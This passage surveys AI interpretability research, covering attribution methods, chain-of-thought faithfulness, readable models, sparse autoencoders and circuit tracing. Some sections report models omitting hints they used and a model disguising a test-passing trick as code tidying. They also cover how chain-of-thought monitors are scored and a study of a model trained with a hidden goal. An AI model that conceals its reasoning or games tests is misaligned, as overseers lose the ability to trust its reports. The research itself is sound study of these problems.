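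The theorem requires a "mildly rich" class of models, which in this example means that the models can bend between the baseline and the input. Two ReLU units are enough. It also assumes the user lacks strong knowledge of the data or of how training chooses a model. Bilodeau and colleagues applied it to two common uses of such scores, advising people how to get a different decision and checking whether a model relies on a misleading feature. They also proved that the methods lead to wrong conclusions with significant probability even for models too simple for the theorem.

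The counting network shows how misleading the scores can be. With both inputs on, its output is 0, the same as at a baseline of (0, 0). In either order, switching on the first input adds 1 to the output and switching on the second subtracts 1, so each input's average contribution, its Shapley value, is 0. A user might conclude that neither input mattered, yet switching off either one would change the output to 1.

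Defenders of these methods can reply that the theorem covers every model in the class, whereas training tends to produce particular kinds. If training favours functions that are nearly linear between the baseline and the input, a score of 1 is good evidence that the output will rise. This is consistent with the theorem, but users would need evidence that their own network is nearly linear there. The theorem does not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete and are correct by definition for small enough changes.

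Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. In the example, a single run at x = 1.1 is enough to tell f from g, since f returns 1.1 and g returns 0.9.

Another approach is to score groups of inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for separate inputs fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, but it also has a positive result for group scores. For example, at (1, 1), each input has a Shapley value of 0.5 for both x1·x2 and (x1 + x2)/2, although setting one input to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the average only to 0.5. An explanation that can score the pair as a unit can distinguish the two functions.

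### Interchangeable inputs

Underspecification can also cause scores to change when a company retrains its model. Suppose a lender's data include salary and monthly bank deposits, which are nearly always the same. One trained model may rely on salary and another on deposits, with equal accuracy.

A faithful ranking puts salary first for one model and deposits first for the other. A ranking that stays the same for both must therefore be wrong about one of them, unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves more generally that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete (giving every input a place) when inputs are correlated. The proof checker Lean has verified this theorem. The paper recommends averaging the scores over M separately trained models, which makes their variance fall in proportion to 1/M but leaves correlated inputs tied.

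This kind of average is useful to a lender that wants to know which information matters in general. It is less useful to a rejected applicant, because only one model made the decision, and that model may have given no weight to their deposits.

### A model's own account

A user can ask a language model why it gave an answer, but the model replies by generating new text, which may not describe the computation that produced the answer. (A later section describes a model that gives a wrong account of its own arithmetic.) A chain of thought is more promising because the model writes it before the answer and can use it to work out the answer.

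To test whether a model uses its chain of thought, researchers have cut the chain short, inserted mistakes into it and paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after a cut, the model probably didn't need the missing steps. *Lie to Me* (2026), which discusses this work, notes that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models mention information that affects their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions from two collections, MMLU and the harder GPQA, with and without a hint at the answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and an answer hidden in the data accompanying the question. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged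 the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%.

These rates do not measure the share of all reasoning that is faithful. If a hint names the answer, a model can use it without writing anything down, which is harder to do with a calculation that takes many steps. Still, many uses of a chain of thought depend on models reporting influences of this kind, such as a user's opinion or a leaked answer.

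Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested for it with pairs of opposing yes-or-no questions. If a model answers yes both when asked whether A is larger than B and when asked whether B is larger than A, each argument may look reasonable, but at least one is a rationalisation. Models trained to think at length before answering were more faithful than others, but not perfectly so. In *Lie to Me*, three such models, including DeepSeek-R1, were also substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts in tests with one kind of hint.

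### Models that write less down

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their newest models do more work without writing it down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, Astra did a task, and another model, the monitor, had to answer a question about what Astra had done. In some tests, the question was whether a deliberate change, such as a hint, had influenced Astra's answer. In others, it was which steps Astra had taken, or whether its output had some measurable property.

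The score, g-mean², is the share of true cases that the monitor flags multiplied by the share of false cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. A monitor that gets 90% of true cases and 80% of false cases right scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0. Monitors given only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, including some that were empty or nearly empty. The difference narrowed when the chains were longer.

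Length did not explain the results of some tests. In one set of health questions, the deliberate change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought contained what looked like independent reasons for them, much as in Chen's experiment. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a trick for passing the tests as routine code tidying, whereas Sol more openly called it a way round the rules. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

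Astra's visible behaviour was more informative than Sol's. Its final answers to those same health questions mentioned the influence more often, and monitors that saw only actions and final answers did better overall with Astra. But monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

Astra can also do far more than earlier models without reasoning in writing. OpenAI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI had earlier found that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought even when told that someone was monitoring them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The company has seen no sign that Astra can hide reasoning inside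 unrelated text, so tasks that need a lot of reasoning may still leave a readable trace. It also found Astra less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions.

In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, citing that model's system card. This ability does not make the written reasoning false, but it means readers cannot infer from a short chain of thought that the model did little reasoning. Lindsey treats this as a reason to monitor activations directly.

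### Explanations that users can check

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them understand a model. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal asked people to predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. LIME explanations improved people's predictions on tabular data, but people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that adding explanations to an AI system's advice made people more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right.

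A better sign is that the explanation lets users predict something they can check. The rejected applicant can test a counterfactual by resubmitting the application with £2,000 less debt. A saliency map that highlights the surgical ink around a mole gives a dermatologist a reason to compare moles with and without ink, as Winkler's team did.

If the map doesn't highlight the ink, the dermatologist learns much less, because the network may still rely on it. Written reasoning has the same asymmetry. A chain of thought that mentions a leaked answer is good reason to discard the result, but one that doesn't mention it is weak evidence that the model worked the answer out, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not mention three quarters of the hints it had used.

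## Models built to be readable

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that decisions about bail, loans or medical treatment should rely on models people can read directly, rather than on black boxes explained after the fact.

Her main objection is that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would make the black box unnecessary, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it misdescribes one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which.

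An explanation that predicts a model's output well may still rely on inputs the model does not use. In Rudin's data, race is correlated with age and criminal record, so a rule based on race can give similar predictions to a model that uses only age and criminal record. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica was misled in this way about COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica's journalists fitted a simple model that included race, then accused COMPAS of depending on race.

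Judges also need to combine a score with what they know about the case, which is hard if they can't see what the score leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also requires more than 130 pieces of information. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99^130) will contain at least one error.

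### Three rules in place of 130 answers

Rudin's alternative comes from CORELS, a program that learns short lists of rules from data. Its list predicts an arrest within two years if a person

- is male and aged 18 to 20, or
- is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, or
- has more than three prior offences.

The list predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. Neither is very accurate. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time on data from the same county, and that a formula using only age and previous convictions was about as accurate.

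CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can prove, without examining each one, that most of them cannot be the best. It took less than a minute on the Florida data.

The comparison is a good reason not to buy a secret formula, but it is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem. COMPAS is not a product of machine learning. Experts designed it, and Rudin herself thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

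Her other cases are more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. A readable model, which adds up a separate contribution from each input, predicted defaults as well as a black box and won a prize. On a fixed set of records about New York's power grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Engineers who could read the simple models then found mistakes in the records, and correcting them improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm had.

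Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would only require sellers to report how accurate the readable alternatives are.

### Why a simple model often exists

The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f in a class that satisfy

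training error of f ≤ lowest training error in the class + θ

If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to the set.

D'Amour and colleagues treated variety among equally accurate models as a danger, because fifty image classifiers with the same score behaved differently on altered pictures. Rudin treats it as an opportunity to choose a simpler model. Complicated functions often have simpler ones close to them, as a wiggly curve has a smoother curve that nearly follows it. If the Rashomon set, the set of models that perform about equally well, is large enough to contain a complicated model and its near neighbours, it probably contains a simpler one too.

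It is usually impossible to list the whole set, but *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) suggests running several standard methods first. If they all perform about equally well, that is a sign that the set is large, and it is worth making the greater effort to find a readable model.

### What noise does

In August 2026 Rudin told Scallan (2026), in *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, that noise makes it statistically harder to tell simple models from complex ones. Suppose a complex model has an error of 10% and a simple one 15%. If chance then flips 20% of the labels, the errors become

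noisy error = 0.2 + 0.6 × original error

which gives 26% and 29%. The gap has shrunk from five points to three, so with θ at four points the simple model now belongs to the Rashomon set. The scores also become less reliable. With 1,000 test cases, the typical sampling error for the complex model rises from 0.9 to 1.4 points.

Semenova and colleagues describe how noise in data leads analysts to simpler models. Noise makes the loss vary more from case to case, which widens the gap between training error and expected error. Analysts notice the gap when they test on held-out data, so they switch to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models is good. This share is called the Rashomon ratio. When the researchers added label noise to four real datasets, held-out tests favoured shallower decision trees. On 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was larger for simpler classes.

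The last step proves less than Rudin needs, because the ratio can rise when the class loses many bad models, even if none of the even simpler models is good. Her argument depends mainly on the third step, which requires a comparison that analysts must make again for each dataset.

### Images, speech and language

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language. She explains this by the low noise in these problems, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) likewise makes an exception to the argument for labels that a complicated function determines without noise. Speech recognition is presumably another exception, because listeners mostly agree on the words in a clear recording.

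Simple models predict the next word far worse than large networks do, even though the problem is noisy by Rudin's own definition, since several words can follow "So long and thanks for". Noise alone therefore does not ensure that a simple model will do well. One reason may be that language models train on trillions of tokens, and in the bound that Semenova and colleagues use, the effect of noise shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Another is that nobody knows of a class of readable functions that comes close to what these networks compute. A single pixel or sound sample means nothing to a person on its own, unlike inputs such as age and prior offences.

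For images, Rudin recommends networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might identify a sparrow by scoring how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples, then adding up the weighted scores. These prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were built from. A user can follow the final sum, but a deep network still determines which parts count as similar.

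### Predicting named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model splits the computation in two:

concepts = g(input)
answer = f(concepts)

For an X-ray of a knee, g might estimate whether there are bone spurs, and f might calculate the severity of arthritis from that and other findings. If f is a weighted sum, a doctor can follow the calculation. A doctor who sees that g has missed a bone spur can also correct that finding and have f recalculate the severity. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reports errors comparable to those of standard networks.

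The training data must include labels for the concepts as well as the answers, and *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023) points out that many tasks have no such labels. The first half, g, is still an ordinary deep network. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, though that finding relies on attribution methods, which have faults. Another problem is concept leakage, in which a unit carries information beyond its label. A unit labelled "sports", for example, may also carry information about gender, which f can then use. A doctor or auditor would see the right number, but its label would describe only part of the information it carries.

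### A language model with 33,000 named concepts

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced in February a language model with a concept bottleneck and eight billion parameters. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how it works. An ordinary transformer first computes a vector for each position in the text. A small module then rewrites that vector as

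named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

The model's final step is linear, so the score for each possible token is exactly the sum of three contributions. The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and three times as many unnamed ones, which it learned without labels. It uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for any one token.

On average, concepts account for 88% of the total size of these contributions, but that figure includes the concepts without names. The team kept the remainder because removing it reduced the model's capability too much, and they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

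Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, set a stricter standard, under which only concepts the user understands may affect the output. They call the trade-off between accuracy and readability an artefact of design, and report that language models built to their standard performed as well as equivalent opaque ones.

Steerling-8B's benchmark averages fall towards the lower end of a group of older open models:

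| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of requests and good replies. The two columns average different sets of benchmarks. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the table doesn't isolate how much readability reduces performance. Madsen and colleagues therefore also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and concluded that the performance loss it causes does not grow with scale. This is encouraging, but the smallest models make the trend hard to interpret, because the module took up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, compared with 4% in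 Steerling-8B.

If the named concepts drive the output, changing them should correct mistakes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. Steerling-8B missed 85 of the 132 dangerous cases written by a physician. The researchers picked the 20 concepts most associated with each kind of danger and set them to different strengths. The best setting, which oddly switched these concepts off, corrected 17 of the 85 misses but made 25 of the 47 correct answers wrong. Changing random concepts corrected 26 misses and made 29 correct answers wrong, which was not significantly different. The model was poor at this task to begin with, which made the test a hard one, but the concept names did not help the researchers choose what to change.

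### Networks with most weights set to zero

OpenAI has tried to make the inside of a transformer readable without choosing any concepts in advance. In an ordinary network, each neuron has so many connections that its role is hard to describe. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, down to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models.

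To measure readability, the researchers devised 20 tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a loss of 0.15 with the rest of the network held at its average activations. At that loss, the model typically gives the right answer a probability of 86%. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

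For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense model of similar ability. The team also could not keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable dense ones.

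The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark and another registers whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text.

One circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It marks every opening bracket, averages the marks over the text so far, and checks whether the average is above a threshold. If each mark counts as 1, two brackets among 10 tokens average 0.2, but two among 40 average 0.05, the same as one among 20. The model should therefore mistake long nested lists for simple ones, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers knew which new inputs to test because they had read the circuit, whereas black-box testers usually lack such guidance.

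Each of these circuits took a researcher about a day to interpret, and the team chose tasks that looked simple. Later work has extended the idea. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights individually, a far larger fraction than in dense models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) limits how many neurons are active at once and reports that moderately wider layers can make up for the resulting loss in performance.

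### What readability costs

| Task | Readable design | Cost compared with opaque models | What people can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting rearrest | three rules | none found | everything |
| Predicting loan defaults | sum of separate contributions | none found | everything |
| Identifying birds | prototype network | little or none | the final comparison |
| Grading arthritis from X-rays | concept bottleneck | little or none | the step from concepts to answer |
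| General text | Steerling-8B | below most rivals, with less training | part of the final sum |
| Python code | weight-sparse transformer | 100 to 1,000 times the computing power | circuits for simple tasks |

Rudin is right that people can often use a model they can read in full without losing accuracy, provided the inputs already mean something to them. For images, the designs that keep their accuracy leave most of the network opaque. Nobody has yet built a language model that is both readable throughout and competitive with the best.

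### Whether a readable model explains its generalisation

Learning theory can explain the small generalisation gap of a rule list. Suppose CORELS chooses three rules from 100 possible conditions, and each rule and the default can predict either arrest or no arrest. There are then at most 16 million lists (200³ × 2). With 10,000 training cases, the classical bound for a finite class gives a margin of 3.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. The same bound was vacuous for a network with a million parameters.

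CORELS also avoids training-opacity. It returns the list with the best score whatever the order of the examples, so anyone with the data can verify why that list was chosen. But when the Rashomon set is large, many other lists score almost as well, and a small change in the data can produce a quite different list. The bound also doesn't explain why age and prior offences predict arrests in Florida, or guarantee that they will in another state.

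The readable networks explain less because gradient descent produced them. The bracket circuit shows why the model handles short nested lists and fails on long ones, but not why training arrived at an average instead of a running count. In Steerling-8B, a user can see that a concept such as "state elections" raised a word's score. But to explain why the concept became active in the right place in a text the model had never seen, the user would have to understand the ordinary transformer underneath.

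## Features and circuits inside language models

Nearly all language models in use are ordinary transformers, which nobody designed to be easy to understand. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who have explained how a small network adds modulo 113, try to work out how these models work too. They look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, and circuits, which are connected parts of the network that carry out a computation. In a large model, it isn't obvious what the parts are.

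### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, although the neuron seems the natural unit to study because it has a single activation that anyone with white-box access can record. Each hidden neuron in the counting network has one function, but in InceptionV1, an image classifier, researchers found a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, a team at Anthropic found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages browsers send to websites). Someone who sees that this neuron is active can't tell which of the four is present.

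Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They seemed so common that much of the field gave up on interpreting single neurons, but Cammarata now argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence.

### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions in activation space, one for each feature.

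Take two neurons and three features, A, B and C, with directions spread evenly around a circle:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

When a feature is active, the network adds the feature's direction to the activations. The activations here can be negative, as they can in the residual stream. To read a feature back, the next layer multiplies each activation by the matching entry of the feature's direction, adds the products and applies a ReLU.

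| Active features | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is active, it is recovered exactly, because the ReLU removes the negative readings for the other two. When two are active, each is recovered at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. All three features affect the first neuron's activation, so anyone who studied that neuron alone would find it polysemantic.

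In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the networks kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks kept all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

Larger networks have room for many more features. With 10,000 random directions in 512 dimensions, two directions typically overlap by about 0.04, where 1 means they are identical. Even the closest of the 50 million pairs will almost certainly overlap by less than 0.3. If 20 features are active at once, they typically disturb the reading of another feature by about 0.2. If 500 are active, the disturbance is about 1, as large as the feature itself.

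Elhage's experiment shows that networks can use superposition, but it does not show that language models do. It did suggest that researchers should look for a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at any moment.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that tries to find these directions. Its input, x, is a vector of activations from the model under study. An encoder turns x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the original vector:

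f = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)
x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
loss = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + …)

Training sets the encoder's weights E, the offsets b and c, and the feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Each direction must have length 1, since training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

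With the three features above, the activations (1, 0) could come from A alone at strength 1, or from A at strength 2 with B and C at strength 1 each, because the three directions add up to zero. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the first.

The penalty also distorts the result. If only A is active, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2, the autoencoder reports a strength of 0.9 instead of 1. (Later designs reduce this error, for example by keeping a fixed number of the largest strengths and setting the rest to zero.)

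A more serious problem is that the description with the lowest penalty may not be the most meaningful. Suppose two features at right angles are always active together, each at strength 1. Listing them separately incurs a penalty of 2λ, but a single feature pointing between them has strength 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. David Chanin and colleagues found a related fault in 2024. A feature that seemed to mark words beginning with S stayed inactive on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" encoded the first letter instead. A user who relied on the first feature's label would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the letter.

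In 2023 a team at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences, legal language, Hebrew text and nutrition statements. By May 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at the company had trained an autoencoder with 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token.

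### Labelling a feature and testing the label

The autoencoder's features have numbers but no descriptions. To label one, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active, and a person or a language model writes a short description. They can test the description by having another model use it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. In the 2023 study, the features did better than neurons on this test, and a person who didn't know which were which also rated the features higher.

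Such tests cover only the inputs that activate a feature, but its effects on the model's output can be just as informative. One feature in the small model was active on the word "the", especially in writing about materials science. This narrow feature helps the model predict the noun by raising the probability of next words such as "magnetic", "coupling" and "scattering".

To test what a feature does, researchers change its strength and watch the output. Templeton's team found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active in response to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they set it to ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes about, though its effect may be different at normal strength.

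Many features with sensible labels have little effect on a model's behaviour when researchers strengthen them. In the May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether strengthening it will change the model's behaviour.

### Attribution graphs

A list of active features does not show how a model gets from one to the next. In March 2025, Emmanuel Ameisen, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following these steps, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

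Anthropic's researchers began by training a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, whereas a transcoder uses a sparse set of features to predict a feedforward layer's output from that layer's input. In their version, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

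The researchers then ran the model on one prompt and held its attention patterns fixed at the values they took on that prompt. They also added an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differed from the real output, so that the substitute gave exactly the same answer as the model. With these things fixed, the total input to each feature is a plain sum:

input to feature j = Σ (strength of feature i × weight from i to j) + contributions from tokens, errors and constant terms

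A feature with strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 to another feature contributes 1.5 to it. In an attribution graph, each active feature is a point and each contribution is an arrow. The full graph is too large to read, so a program removes the points that contribute least to the answer, and a researcher groups similar features by hand.

One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph shows a two-step path to this answer, in which features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features that favour naming a capital. It also shows a direct path, in which the model recalls a memorised link between the two cities.

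The researchers tested the second path by replacing the Texas features with California features recorded on a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it output "Constantinople". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not produce these outputs, so this is strong evidence that the intermediate step is real.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

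For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One works with approximate sizes and gives a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and gives a sum ending in 5. Only one number from 88 to 97 ends in 5, so the two results together give 95. As with the circles in the network that adds modulo 113, neither path is enough by itself.

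The feature for last digits was also active in lists of references, where the model was predicting the year a journal volume appeared. If the numbering started from a year ending in 9 and the volume number ends in 6, the year of publication ends in 5. The researchers could recognise this as addition because they had already seen the feature active in an explicit sum.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku described the method taught in schools, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph shows no sign of this procedure. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing it during training. As far as they could tell, the incorrect explanation was not an attempt to deceive anyone.

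The researchers reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, so they are not a representative sample of the method's results. Even in successful cases, analysing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours. Because the method holds attention fixed, it shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to one word rather than another.

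### What the reconstruction loses

Replacing a layer's activations with a reconstruction from its features makes the model much worse, so the features must miss some of what the layer computes. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using an autoencoder with 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. When Anthropic tested its transcoders on a smaller model with 18 layers, a version without error terms predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time.

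Some of the missing information is meaningful. Josh Engels and colleagues found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of an autoencoder's error from the original activations. Templeton's team found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the largest autoencoder had dedicated features for only about 60% of them.

Defenders can reply that an incomplete set of features is still useful, and that larger autoencoders miss fewer features. Attribution graphs also include the error terms as points with their own arrows, so a reader can see when most of an answer comes from them and know not to trust the rest of the graph. These replies are good when someone uses a feature as a clue, but much weaker when someone wants to conclude that a model contains no dangerous feature, since rare concepts are among those most likely to be missing.

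### Simple probes on a practical task

Low reconstruction error matters less if features help with real tasks. In March 2025 Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether features help detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised in ways that the training examples did not cover.

Researchers compared autoencoders with linear probes. A linear probe is a single unit that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations and gives a positive result if the sum is above a threshold. It requires examples, in this case requests labelled harmful or harmless, but no autoencoder.

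The probes did almost perfectly, even on the disguised requests. A classifier using a single autoencoder feature could not fit its training examples. One using about 20 features worked on familiar kinds of request but did clearly worse on the disguised ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

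This result counted against a common argument for readable features. The Google DeepMind team had predicted that a classifier built from a few such features would hold up better on unfamiliar data, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) recall in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team also got poor results when it used autoencoders to remove chosen knowledge from models.

The best defence of autoencoders is that they need no labels, so they can suggest what to look for, whereas a probe can find only what someone has already thought of. For example, nobody could have trained a probe for surgical ink in Winkler's melanoma network before suspecting the ink. Nanda, Engels and colleagues accept this and credit autoencoders with unexpected discoveries, such as features that represent whether a model knows facts about a person or place. They recommend building a labelled dataset once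 there is something definite to study.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Autoencoders helped, but so did searching the training data, so the exercise doesn't show how much the autoencoders' features contributed.

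### Readable features in a random network

Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps by replacing a network's weights with random numbers. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar test on autoencoders by training them on transformers with random weights. They used the standard automatic procedure to label and score the features. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers, although the random transformers had learned nothing.

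The likely reason is that text has structure before any model processes it. A random network still gives the word "electron" a different vector from the word "the", and an autoencoder can pick out that vector. The feature is active only on "electron", so its label is accurate and the feature gets a high score.

This means that a high labelling score doesn't show that a model has learned a concept, but the features of trained models may still be meaningful. Heap's team found that features of trained networks tended to be more abstract, whereas those of random networks mostly tracked single words. Intervention tests are also harder to pass by accident. Swapping features in a random network couldn't make it answer "Sacramento", because it can't name capitals. Researchers should therefore run a random network as a control, and trust a feature's effects more than the neatness of its label.

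### Several circuits for the same behaviour

To find a circuit, researchers often look for a small part of a network that reproduces the whole network's answers when they switch off the rest. More than one part may pass this test.

Suppose a network contains both the counting network and the subtracting network from the first section, averages their outputs, and answers yes if the average is above 0.25. Switching off either half leaves scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the four rows of the table, so the network still answers correctly. One researcher could report that the network counts its inputs and another that it subtracts them, with equally good evidence.

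Maxime Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in real networks, trained on simple logical tasks like this one and small enough to search exhaustively. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and a single circuit often had several possible interpretations. They also started with a candidate algorithm and looked for parts of the network that matched it. Several algorithms matched, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

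The features an autoencoder finds can also depend on its random starting weights. The 2023 Anthropic study found largely similar features in different models. But in 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, an open-weight model, and changed only the starting weights. Only about 30% of the features in one large autoencoder also appeared in a second one trained this way.

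Stricter tests can rule out some rival explanations. In the example with two halves, when the inputs are 1 and 0.6, each half alone scores 0.2 and would answer no, but the whole network scores 0.4 and answers yes. Neither half therefore fully explains the network, which uses both. With a large model, though, nobody can test every candidate circuit or every input.

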